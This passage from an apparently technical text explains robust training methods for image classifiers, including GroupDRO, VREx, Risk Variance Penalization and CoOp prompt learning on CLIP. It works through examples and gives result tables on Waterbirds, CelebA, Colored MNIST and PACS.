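*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the original version in full. At each step, the algorithm draws one example from a randomly chosen group, updates that group's weight, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies the example's gradient by the group's new weight.

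The hyperparameter η controls how fast the weights change. In the example above, with η = 1, one step multiplies the three equal weights by exp(0.2) = 1.22, exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(1.1) = 3.00. Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives the weights in the third column below.

| Domain | Loss | η = 1, 1 step | η = 0.01, 1 step | η = 0.01, 100 steps | η = 0.01, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
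| Photographs | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.332 | 0.21 | 0.000 |
| Paintings | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.333 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Cartoons | 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.335 | 0.51 | 0.997 |

With η = 0.01, a single step barely changes the weights. But if the losses stayed constant, 100 steps would have the same effect as one step at η = 1, because multiplying by exp(0.01 × loss) 100 times is the same as multiplying by exp(loss) once. After 1,000 such steps, cartoons would have almost all the weight. In real training the losses change, and the extra weight on cartoons should lower their loss before this happens.

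The weights depend on all the losses so far, not just the current ones. If two domains i and j start with equal weights, then after T steps

$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \exp\left(\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(L_i^{(t)} - L_j^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

Suppose that after the 100 steps in the table, the loss on cartoons falls to 0.5, the same as the loss on paintings. Cartoons still have 1.8 times the weight of paintings, and that ratio shrinks only once the loss on cartoons drops below the loss on paintings. If η = 0, the weights never change, and the method becomes ERM with equally weighted domains.

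GroupDRO adds little to training time. Sagawa and colleagues measured a difference of less than 5%. They also proved that for convex losses, the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. It is more relevant to a linear probe on frozen CLIP features, because cross-entropy is convex in the weights of a linear classifier.

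### Experiments on known groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on three datasets, each with an attribute that is a misleading guide to the class:

- Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird.
- CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

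They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the images and BERT, a language model, on the sentences. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| GroupDRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong weight decay | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| GroupDRO, strong weight decay | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
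| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| GroupDRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, GroupDRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly any better on MultiNLI, because a large network can fit all of its training data. Both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on even the worst group. When the loss is close to zero on every training example, a model that minimises the average group loss also minimises the maximum. GroupDRO then multiplies each group's weight by about exp(0) = 1, so the weights stop changing, and there is almost no gradient left to reweight. The errors on test images come from poor generalisation within the small groups, since a network can memorise 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise waterbirds on land in new pictures.

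Strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, and Sagawa and colleagues raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. With the stronger penalty on Waterbirds, ERM reached a training accuracy of 97.6% on average but 35.7% on the worst group. GroupDRO reached 97.5% on the worst group, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test images. Early stopping, which meant a single pass through the data for the image models, had a similar effect. Stronger weight decay didn't help BERT, so on MultiNLI the improvement came from early stopping.

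The regularised ERM models are weak baselines, because a practitioner wouldn't choose settings that make ERM so much worse. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, tuning each method separately for worst-group accuracy on validation data. They included a third method, ordinary training with equal sampling from every group.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group / average | CelebA: worst group / average | MultiNLI: worst group / average |
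|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 / 97.0 | 47.8 / 94.9 | 66.4 / 82.8 |
| Equal sampling | 88.0 / 95.1 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 64.8 / 81.2 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

GroupDRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image datasets, equal sampling alone produced more than 85% of the improvement over ERM. DomainBed's ERM baseline already has the benefit of balancing because it uses equal-sized batches from each domain, so GroupDRO can improve on it only by adapting the weights during training.

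Adapting the weights does sometimes matter. On MultiNLI, equal sampling was worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Equal weights aren't the right ones if some groups are harder to fit. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed set of weights would give the same solution as GroupDRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, they showed that such weights may not exist, using an example with two data points where GroupDRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and any fixed weighting gives 1.0.

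They also tried adding a term for group size, since small groups are easier to overfit:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \left\{ \hat{R}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a hyperparameter. With strong weight decay, adding this term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The term would do little for most domain generalisation datasets, because their domains are large and similar in size. At C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, it adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest Waterbirds group and 0.03 to the loss of the largest. On PACS, it would add 0.05 for photographs and 0.03 for sketches.

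### GroupDRO on CLIP features

CLIP also performs poorly on groups like these. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared GroupDRO with other ways of adapting CLIP, including their own method, PPA. The table shows some of their results, in percent, with the ViT-L/14 image encoder.

| Method | Labels on the training images | Waterbirds: worst group / average | CelebA: worst group / average |
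|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | none | 26.5 / 88.2 | 27.0 / 85.9 |
| ERM | class | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| GroupDRO | class and group | 90.8 / 96.4 | 88.3 / 91.2 |
| PPA | class | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |

GroupDRO beat ERM on worst-group accuracy by 25 points on Waterbirds and 60 points on CelebA, but its average accuracy was 1.2 and 3.5 points lower. Unlike ERM, GroupDRO used a group label for every training image. PPA did about as well as GroupDRO without group labels for the training images. It first removes the directions of the class names' text vectors from the image features and trains a linear classifier on what remains. That classifier has to rely on other cues, such as the background, so the images it gets wrong are likely to belong to rare groups. PPA then trains a second linear classifier that corrects for the size of these guessed groups. PPA still needed group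 labels for the validation images, because Zhu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on them.

GroupDRO clearly beats ERM, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline and is less certain than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues state that they froze the backbone and that ERM is a linear classifier, but their GroupDRO numbers match, after rounding, those in an earlier paper, *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024). Their ERM numbers for CLIP's ResNet-50 match those of a linear probe in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022). The two methods were therefore probably not run under the same conditions. In *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, where ERM trains only CLIP's projection head, ERM with a Vision Transformer reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.9% on Waterbirds and 23.3% on CelebA. GroupDRO's lead over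 that baseline is even larger, at 33 and 65 points. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 7.9% in one paper and 45.6% in the other.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports a comparison with a clearer set-up, in which every method trained only the projection layers and kept both encoders frozen. On Waterbirds with a higher-resolution ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 58.1% with ERM and 90.8% with GroupDRO. Further training with CLIP's own contrastive loss, using captions made from the class names, reached 89.7% without group labels on the training images. Its average accuracy was also higher than GroupDRO's, at 97.2% compared with 94.1%. With a ResNet-50, the contrastive loss had the higher worst-group accuracy, at 77.1% compared with 73.7% for GroupDRO. Group labels still helped to decide when to stop training, but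 changing the loss function was enough to get most of GroupDRO's improvement over ERM in this experiment.

These methods can do well with a frozen backbone because CLIP's features already contain most of the information they need. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) tested this on 29 CelebA attributes that are correlated with gender. A linear classifier on ViT-L/14 features, trained with a method designed to correct for such correlations, exceeded 75% worst-group accuracy on more than 25 of them. The hard part is learning the right classifier from skewed data. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 36.6% with zero-shot CLIP to 7.9% with an ordinary linear probe on ResNet-50 features. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs with groups of nearly equal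 size, the same kind of probe raised it from 6.0% to 53.3%.

Freezing the backbone should also make zero training loss less of a problem, since a linear classifier has far fewer parameters with which to memorise rare images. Fine-tuning all of CLIP with GroupDRO will probably require strong weight decay or early stopping, as with the ResNet-50 above.

A model with high worst-group accuracy may still rely on the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, and scored how well the highlighted area matched the bird. With the ResNet-50, the score for the worst group was 0.48 before training, 0.14 after ERM and 0.27 after GroupDRO. With the ViT-L/14, GroupDRO scored 0.64 and ERM 0.68, even though GroupDRO was 33 points more accurate on that group. GradCAM is an imperfect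 guide to what a model uses, but these results suggest that GroupDRO can even out accuracy on land and water without removing the dependence on background, so the model might still fail on a bird in a city street.

### From known groups to a new domain

All of these experiments concern subpopulation shift, which both Zhu and colleagues and *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* distinguish from domain generalisation. The guarantee that GroupDRO offers is that if the target distribution is a mixture of the source domains, then

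$$R_{m+1}(\theta) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e R_e(\theta) \le \max_{e} R_e(\theta)$$

If the target is not a mixture of the training domains, as with sketches in PACS, its loss can exceed the worst training-domain loss, so a low worst-domain loss does not guarantee a low target loss. VREx, discussed in the next section, widens the set of distributions by allowing negative weights on the training domains.

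GroupDRO could still help if the target resembles the hardest source domain. In the earlier example, the first model had losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and the second had losses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If the target behaves like cartoons, the second model's loss is lower by 0.3. If it behaves like an equal mixture of photographs and paintings, the first model is better, with a loss of 0.35 compared with 0.65. Without target data, we cannot tell which case applies.

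Results on two other datasets suggest that large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA need not carry over to new kinds of image. BAR contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, with different settings in the training and test images. In Living-17, the test images can show different varieties of an animal from those in training. Zhu and colleagues moved 5% of the test images into the training set so that every group would appear there, which a true test of domain generalisation would not allow. Even so, with ViT-L/14, PPA beat ERM on the worst group by only 2.5 points on BAR and 1.0 point on Living-17, compared with 21 points on Waterbirds and 62 on CelebA. ERM was already fairly accurate on BAR and Living-17, at 89.0% and 84.0%, so there was less room for improvement. Zhu and colleagues did not report GroupDRO results on either dataset.

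A source domain can also have a high loss for reasons that training cannot fix. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that GroupDRO works as intended only if the groups have similar amounts of label noise. Suppose a task has two classes, and a tenth of the labels in one domain are wrong at random. Unless the model memorises the wrong labels, its average cross-entropy loss on that domain cannot fall below about 0.33. If the other two domains have a loss of 0.1, then after 2,000 steps at η = 0.01, the noisy domain will have about 98% of the weight. The losses on the clean domains could also rise to 0.33 without worsening the objective, which depends only on the highest loss.

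A domain that is merely hard can have the same effect. Many of the quickdraw doodles in DomainNet are difficult to recognise, so quickdraw may well keep the highest loss when it is a source domain. GroupDRO would then concentrate on doodles even if the target were photographs. ERM with equal batches gives each source domain a fixed share of the weight, which is a fifth in DomainNet.

Domain labels may also fail to identify the images that a model gets wrong. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land form their own group, but a domain label would give only the background. Consider a classifier that ignores the bird and calls everything on land a landbird and everything on water a waterbird. On the training images, it is 98.4% accurate on land and 85.2% on water. Both accuracies are fairly high, but the classifier gets every waterbird on land wrong. If a shortcut works equally well in all the source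 domains, their losses will be similar, the weights will stay nearly equal, and GroupDRO will do almost the same as ERM.

Group labels don't have to be perfect to be useful. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which gave 64 groups. GroupDRO trained with these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is closely related to gender, the attribute behind the errors. There is no comparable reason to expect the difference between paintings and cartoons to be closely related to whatever causes errors on sketches.

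One could instead treat each combination of class and domain as a group, which is closer to how GroupDRO is used on Waterbirds. With three source domains, this gives 21 groups on PACS and 195 on OfficeHome. PACS has about 360 images per group, but OfficeHome has about 60, close to the 56 images of waterbirds on land. A full network could easily memorise groups of that size, so the method would again depend on strong regularisation. The finer groups would show when the model fails on a class in one source domain, but they would still include no images from the target domain.

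## VREx: penalising unequal losses across domains

VREx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises differences between the domain risks, because the target domain may differ from the source domains in the same way that they differ from one another, but to a greater degree. If a model has a loss of 0.2 on photographs, 0.5 on paintings and 1.1 on cartoons, its loss may rise further on images that look even less like photographs. There is less reason to expect this if its loss is the same on all three. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) developed the method as an extension of GroupDRO in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

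### From negative weights to a variance penalty

The mixtures that GroupDRO guards against have no negative weights. Minimax risk extrapolation, the first of Krueger and colleagues' two methods, lets the weights go down to −α:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\substack{q_1+\dots+q_m=1 \\ q_e \ge -\alpha}} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e R_e(\theta)$$

At the maximum, every domain has weight −α except the worst, which has weight 1 + (m−1)α. With α = 1 and the three losses above, the weights are −1, −1 and 3, and the objective is 3 × 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.6. At α = 0 the method is the same as GroupDRO. As α grows, the objective penalises differences between the losses more heavily, until only models with equal losses are acceptable.

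A combination with negative weights may not match any possible dataset. If dogs make up 20% of the photographs, 40% of the paintings and 10% of the cartoons, then weights of −1, −1 and 3 produce a dataset that is −30% dogs. It is safer to think of the method as reweighting losses than as training for a set of imaginary domains.

Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler, more stable and more effective. VREx adds the variance of the domain risks to their average:

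$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m), \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(R_e-\bar{R}\right)^2$$

Here R̄ is the mean of the domain risks, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting β = 0 gives ERM with equally weighted domains. The original paper sums the risks in the first term, whereas *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) and other later papers average them, as here. With three domains, β = 30 in the summed version has the same effect as β = 10 in the averaged one, apart from an overall factor of three, so values of β from different papers may not be comparable. DomainBed writes the weight as λ.

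In the example, the mean loss is 0.6 and the variance is 0.14, so the objective is 0.74 at β = 1. The second model from the GroupDRO section, with losses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, has a higher mean (0.7) but a variance of 0.007. Its VREx objective is lower than the first model's whenever β is above 0.75.

VREx can also select a model that is worse on every source domain. A third model with a loss of 0.9 on all three domains is worse than the second model on each of them, and GroupDRO would reject it. VREx would select it at any β above 30 because its losses have zero variance.

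### The weight on each domain

Differentiating the objective shows how much each domain contributes to a training step. The derivative of the variance with respect to R_e is (2/m)(R_e − R̄), so the gradient of the whole objective is

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} w_e \nabla_\theta R_e(\theta), \qquad w_e = \frac{1}{m}\left(1 + 2\beta\left(R_e-\bar{R}\right)\right)$$

The weights always sum to 1. Unlike GroupDRO's weights, they depend only on the current losses and can be negative. The table lists the weights for the example losses and for the same losses divided by ten.

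| Domain | Loss | β = 1 | β = 10 | Loss ÷ 10 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.2 | 0.07 | −2.33 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Paintings | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Cartoons | 1.1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

At β = 1, VREx trains mostly on cartoons and hardly at all on photographs. A domain gets a negative weight when its loss is more than 1/(2β) below the mean. At β = 10, photographs and paintings both have negative weights, which push their losses up. Their losses can still fall if the changes that reduce the loss on cartoons also reduce theirs. Krueger and colleagues accept that raising the loss on easy domains is counter-intuitive, but argue that it can be necessary if the model does well on them by using a feature that fails elsewhere.

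Dividing the losses by ten divides their mean by ten and their variance by a hundred, so the penalty becomes ten times smaller relative to the mean. β = 10 then gives the same domain weights that β = 1 gave with the original losses. If β stays at 1, the weights are almost equal and VREx is close to ERM.

This matters for CLIP because a pretrained model can reach small training losses quickly. A value of β that worked for a network trained from scratch may then have almost no effect. The penalty also weakens during training as the losses fall, unless β rises to compensate.

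### When to switch the penalty on

Training usually begins with a warm-up period in which β is zero or small. An untrained classifier gives every class about the same probability, so on the seven classes of PACS its loss is about ln 7 ≈ 1.95 on every domain and the variance is close to zero. Learning is likely to lower the loss on some domains sooner than others, which raises the variance, so a large penalty at this stage discourages learning. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which applied VREx to predicting adverse events in intensive care, describes the warm-up as a way to learn a preliminary model before penalising it. The number of warm-up steps is another hyperparameter to tune.

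Switching the penalty on too late also weakens its effect, because a network that has memorised its training data has almost no loss left to equalise. Krueger and colleagues found that on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits, ordinary ERM eventually made the VREx penalty tiny, even though ERM does not optimise that penalty. The model had fitted every training image while still using the misleading feature, and by then the penalty's gradient was too small to change that.

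In the VREx paper's experiments, good accuracy depended on increasing the penalty at the right time, which was after about 100 passes through the data. The paper suggests increasing it when training accuracy starts to pull away from validation accuracy, which requires only source data. This rule came from looking at runs on Colored MNIST and was not tested on another task.

How much warm-up CLIP needs probably depends on how the classifier is initialised. A classifier that starts from the text vectors of the class names already makes useful predictions, so the penalty can't keep it at equal probabilities in the same way. The penalty can keep a linear probe there if all its weights start at zero, even though CLIP's features are good.

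### Colored MNIST

The best results for VREx come from Colored MNIST, a dataset from earlier work on a related method, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which aims to learn features on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so digit shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. Colour predicts the label for 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the target domain. A model that relies on colour therefore does well in training and very badly on the target.

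| Method | Accuracy on training domains (%) | Accuracy on target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| GroupDRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| Minimax risk extrapolation | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| VREx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Trained on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

GroupDRO fails here because a model that uses only colour can have a lower loss in every training domain than a model that uses only shape. Suppose the colour model gives a probability of 0.85 to the class that the colour suggests, and the shape model gives 0.75 to the class that the shape suggests. The colour model's loss is 0.51 in the first training domain and 0.34 in the second, while the shape model's is 0.56 in both. ERM and GroupDRO therefore both select the colour model, whereas VREx selects the shape model once β exceeds about 19. On the target, the colour model's loss is 1.72 and the shape model's is still 0.56.

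The problem is to find such a β without using target data. For these experiments, Krueger and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from the IRM work and changed only the penalty. They also note that some of the accuracies in their table came from tuning on the test set. On DomainBed's version of the task, with hyperparameters chosen on source data, VREx scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%, averaged over runs with each of the three domains as the target. This is not surprising. A model that uses only colour gets 85% of the source validation images right, while one that uses only shape can't get more than 75%, so choosing the model with the best source accuracy rejects the shape-based models that VREx is meant to find.

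Good settings are also rare. Krueger and colleagues made three harder versions of the dataset, in which the training domains also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. For each level of difference, they tried 340 random combinations of hyperparameters. Where the domains differed most, IRM never beat chance. VREx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials in the three versions, so finding a good setting without target data would take a lot of luck.

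Colored MNIST also fits the method's assumption unusually well. Its target is 8 times the first training domain minus 7 times the second (8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%), so minimax risk extrapolation with α = 7 includes the target among the combinations it guards against. In PACS, no weighted combination of photographs, paintings and cartoons produces sketches, even with negative weights. Equal losses on the three source styles may still help with sketches, but the extrapolation argument doesn't guarantee it.

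### The causal argument for equal losses

Another argument for VREx comes from causal models. Suppose that the causes of a label determine it in the same way in every domain, while its relationship to other features varies. A model that relies only on the causes should then be equally accurate in every domain. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* proves that, for one family of causal models, such a predictor has the same cross-entropy loss on every domain. VREx needs the converse, that a model with equal losses relies only on the causes. This does not always hold, because a model that ignores the image and gives every class the same probability also has equal losses.

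Krueger and colleagues prove the reverse under stronger conditions. The inputs must include all the causes of the label, the domains must differ only through interventions on the inputs, and the label must be equally predictable for every input. For linear models with squared error, they require three domains per input variable, each fixing that variable at a different value. If the model has the wrong coefficient for a variable, the losses can be equal for at most two values of that variable, because those values must solve a quadratic equation. Equal losses at three values therefore rule out a wrong coefficient.

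Image datasets don't meet these conditions. Under this theorem, a linear model with ten inputs would need thirty domains, but PACS provides three source domains. A second theorem covers any kind of model, but requires equal losses under every possible intervention. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) also point out in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that such guarantees assume the causal variables are observed. The guarantees don't apply when the data are a complicated function of hidden variables, as pixels probably are.

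### Where equal losses mislead

Domains can have unequal losses because one has noisier labels. In the GroupDRO section's example, a tenth of the labels in one of three domains are wrong. GroupDRO lets the losses on the two clean domains rise to the noisy domain's minimum of about 0.33, but VREx pushes them up. Even if the clean losses could fall to zero, the VREx objective is lowest when they are about 0.18 at β = 10 and 0.31 at β = 100.

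Label noise that differs between domains can lead VREx to the wrong features. Krueger and colleagues analysed a simple linear model in which X₁ causes the label Y, and Y causes X₂. If the amount of noise in X₂ differs between domains, the only way to equalise the losses is to ignore X₂, which gives the causal model. If the noise in Y differs instead, the only way is to ignore X₁ and predict Y from its effect, X₂. In simulations where the noise in X₂ differed, the mean squared error of the estimated weights was below 0.01 for both risk extrapolation and IRM. In one where the noise in Y differed, the error on the weights for X₂ was 19.2 for risk extrapolation and 0.10 for IRM.

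Differences in difficulty between domains cause the same problem, because VREx penalises a high loss in the same way whether the model has not learned the domain yet or can't learn it. This may partly explain its poor result on DomainNet, where the quickdraw doodles are much harder than the photographs. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) reports that VREx scored 33.6% on DomainNet and ERM 40.9%, using a ResNet-50 and hyperparameters chosen on source data.

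Equal losses are also weak evidence when there are few source domains, or when they are too alike. If colour predicted 85% of the labels in both training domains of Colored MNIST, a model that used only colour would have equal losses, and the VREx penalty would be zero. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, extend VREx from a fixed list of domains to a probability distribution over domains. For their own related methods, they prove that the training domains must in some sense cover all the possible test domains. In their example, photographs of animals on grass and in deserts might prepare a model for a landscape that is half grass and half desert, or perhaps for a forest, but probably not for outer space.

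### Risk Variance Penalization

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that the variance penalty doesn't actually follow from minimax risk extrapolation. They replaced the variance with its square root, the standard deviation s:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \lambda\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)}$$

For any given model, the minimax objective equals the mean loss plus some multiple of s. With two domains, the multiple is the same for every model, so the two methods are equivalent. With three domains, the multiple can vary by a factor of two depending on how the losses are spread, so the equivalence is only approximate.

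The change also solves the scaling problem. The weight on each domain is now

$$w_e = \frac{1}{m}\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{R_e-\bar{R}}{s}\right)$$

Dividing all the losses by ten leaves these weights unchanged. The drawback is that very small differences count as much as large ones. Losses of 0.100, 0.101 and 0.103 in three domains produce nearly the same weights as losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, even though the gaps between the first three could easily be noise from the choice of images in the batch.

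Xie and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing λ without a search. They treat the n source domains as a random sample from all possible domains. For a fixed model, the central limit theorem then gives an approximate upper limit on the average loss over all domains. Setting λ to 1.96/√n makes the objective equal to the limit that holds with 97.5% probability. The example has three source domains, so λ is 1.13, the weights are −0.07, 0.23 and 0.84, and the objective is 1.02.

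That limit is only a rough guide. Three domains are too few for the central limit theorem, and the usual small-sample correction, Student's t distribution, would give a λ of about 3.0. The photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS are also not a random sample of styles. Finally, the limit applies to the average over domains, so a single domain can be worse, as cartoons are here with a loss of 1.1.

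To test the rule, Xie and colleagues trained on PACS with different penalty weights and recorded the accuracy on the worst-performing domain. The table shows their results averaged over the four choices of target domain.

| Penalty weight | VREx (%) | Risk Variance Penalization (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| 10 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 79.3 |
| 100 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 70.7 |

With λ = 1.13, Risk Variance Penalization reached 87.0%, compared with 86.2% for ERM and 86.7% for GroupDRO. These differences are small, given that ERM's accuracy on a single target had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.4 points between runs. All the scores are optimistic because Xie and colleagues reported the best test accuracy at any point in training. The more useful finding is that a badly chosen penalty weight did far less harm with the two variance-based penalties than with IRM. On VLCS, Risk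 Variance Penalization beat ERM by only 0.2 points on average.

Xie and colleagues also trained models on Colored MNIST solely to bring the losses on the two training domains towards a common value, with no incentive to keep that value low. The best accuracy was almost the same as on a version of the data in which the digits carried no information about the label. The models had learned rules based on colour, including the reverse of the one that held in training. The variance penalty therefore doesn't find the right features by itself and depends on the average loss to keep the model accurate.

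None of these experiments used CLIP. Risk Variance Penalization would be reasonable to try on CLIP because its weights don't depend on how small the training losses are. However, it would need large batches from each domain to respond to real differences between domains rather than noise.

### When ERM is already optimal

Rosenfeld and colleagues asked whether any method could improve on ERM over a long series of new domains. In each of the T rounds in their analysis, a learner chooses a model, an adversary who knows the choice picks a test domain, and the learner can then use that domain to update the model. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight.

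Suppose first that every test domain is a mixture of a fixed set of domains, as GroupDRO assumes, and that the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. In the worst case, the regret of any method then grows at least in proportion to log T, even if the method knows the whole set of domains in advance. ERM on all the domains seen so far achieves this rate, so its rate is the best possible.

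Minimax risk extrapolation also lets the adversary use negative weights, which makes the problem much harder to compute. Subtracting one convex loss from another can give a non-convex function. For example, x² and x⁴ + x²/2 are both convex, but twice the first minus the second is 1.5x² − x⁴, which rises as x moves away from zero and then falls without limit. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that its average regret per round shrinks to zero against an adversary who reacts to each choice. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, this guarantee is possible but NP-hard to achieve, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The best possible regret over T rounds then grows in proportion to √T. ERM with random noise added to its objective reaches this rate if it can solve the difficult optimisation problem in each round.

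These results make ERM a strong baseline for VREx, but they don't show that ERM will do best on sketches. A benchmark tests a model once on a single target, and the model can't learn from the result. The guarantees also concern the worst possible sequence of domains, so a method with a correct assumption about the target could do better. Strong convexity holds when a linear probe is trained on frozen CLIP features with weight decay, but not for full fine-tuning.

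## Learned prompts: changing the text input and freezing the model

Prompt learning trains only a few vectors at the text input of a frozen CLIP. Unlike MixUp, GroupDRO and VREx, it leaves the training images and the loss unchanged. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoOp to replace trial-and-error search for good wordings. Wording can matter a lot. The paper reports a gain of more than five points on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, just from adding "a" before the class name.

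### How CoOp works

CLIP's text encoder works on vectors, not words. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each one, and passes the sequence through a transformer. CoOp replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with M trainable vectors, u_1 to u_M, which need not match any real word. Write w_c for the vector or vectors of class name c, and g for the text encoder. The text vector of class c is then

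$$t_c = g(u_1, \dots, u_M, w_c)$$

Classification follows the zero-shot rule, with these text vectors in place of the hand-written ones. Training works like this:

```
set u_1, ..., u_M to small random vectors, or to the vectors for "a photo of a"
repeat until training ends:
    for each class c:  t_c = g(u_1, ..., u_M, w_c), scaled to unit length
    draw a batch of labelled images
    for each image:  v = the frozen image encoder's output, scaled to unit length
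                     P(c) = softmax over the classes of (v · t_c) / τ
    L = the average of −log P(correct class) over the batch
    send the gradient of L back through the text encoder
    update u_1, ..., u_M and nothing else
```

If we ignore the scaling to unit length, the gradient of one image's loss with respect to t_c is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(P(c \mid x) - [c=y]\right)v$$

where [c = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A training step therefore pulls the correct class's text vector towards the image vector and pushes the others away in proportion to their probabilities. For the horse sketch in the first section, the pull on "horse" has strength 0.054, and the pushes on "dog" and "giraffe" have strengths 0.047 and 0.006, before division by τ. A linear probe could make these three moves independently. In CoOp all classes share the same M vectors, so the three gradients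 add up to one change in those vectors, which then moves every class's text vector at once.

With the default M = 16, CoOp trains 16 × 512 = 8,192 parameters. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* that CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder has 150 million parameters, so the prompt is about 0.005% of the model. A linear probe trains 512 weights per class, or 512,000 on ImageNet and 3,584 on PACS, which has seven classes. On PACS, a 16-vector prompt therefore has more trainable parameters than a linear probe, but it can only produce text vectors that the frozen text encoder can output. A version of CoOp with separate vectors for each class helped on some specialised datasets but usually did worse with fewer than eight images per class.

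With 16 labelled images per class and a ResNet-50, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets. The gain was over 45 points on satellite images and 4.8 points on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 58.2% to 63.0%. A linear probe trained on the same ImageNet photographs reached 55.9%, and fine-tuning the image encoder reached only 18.3%. The 18.3% probably reflects badly chosen settings, because Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on 16 photographs per class, with a different image encoder, and gained three points.

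### What freezing protects

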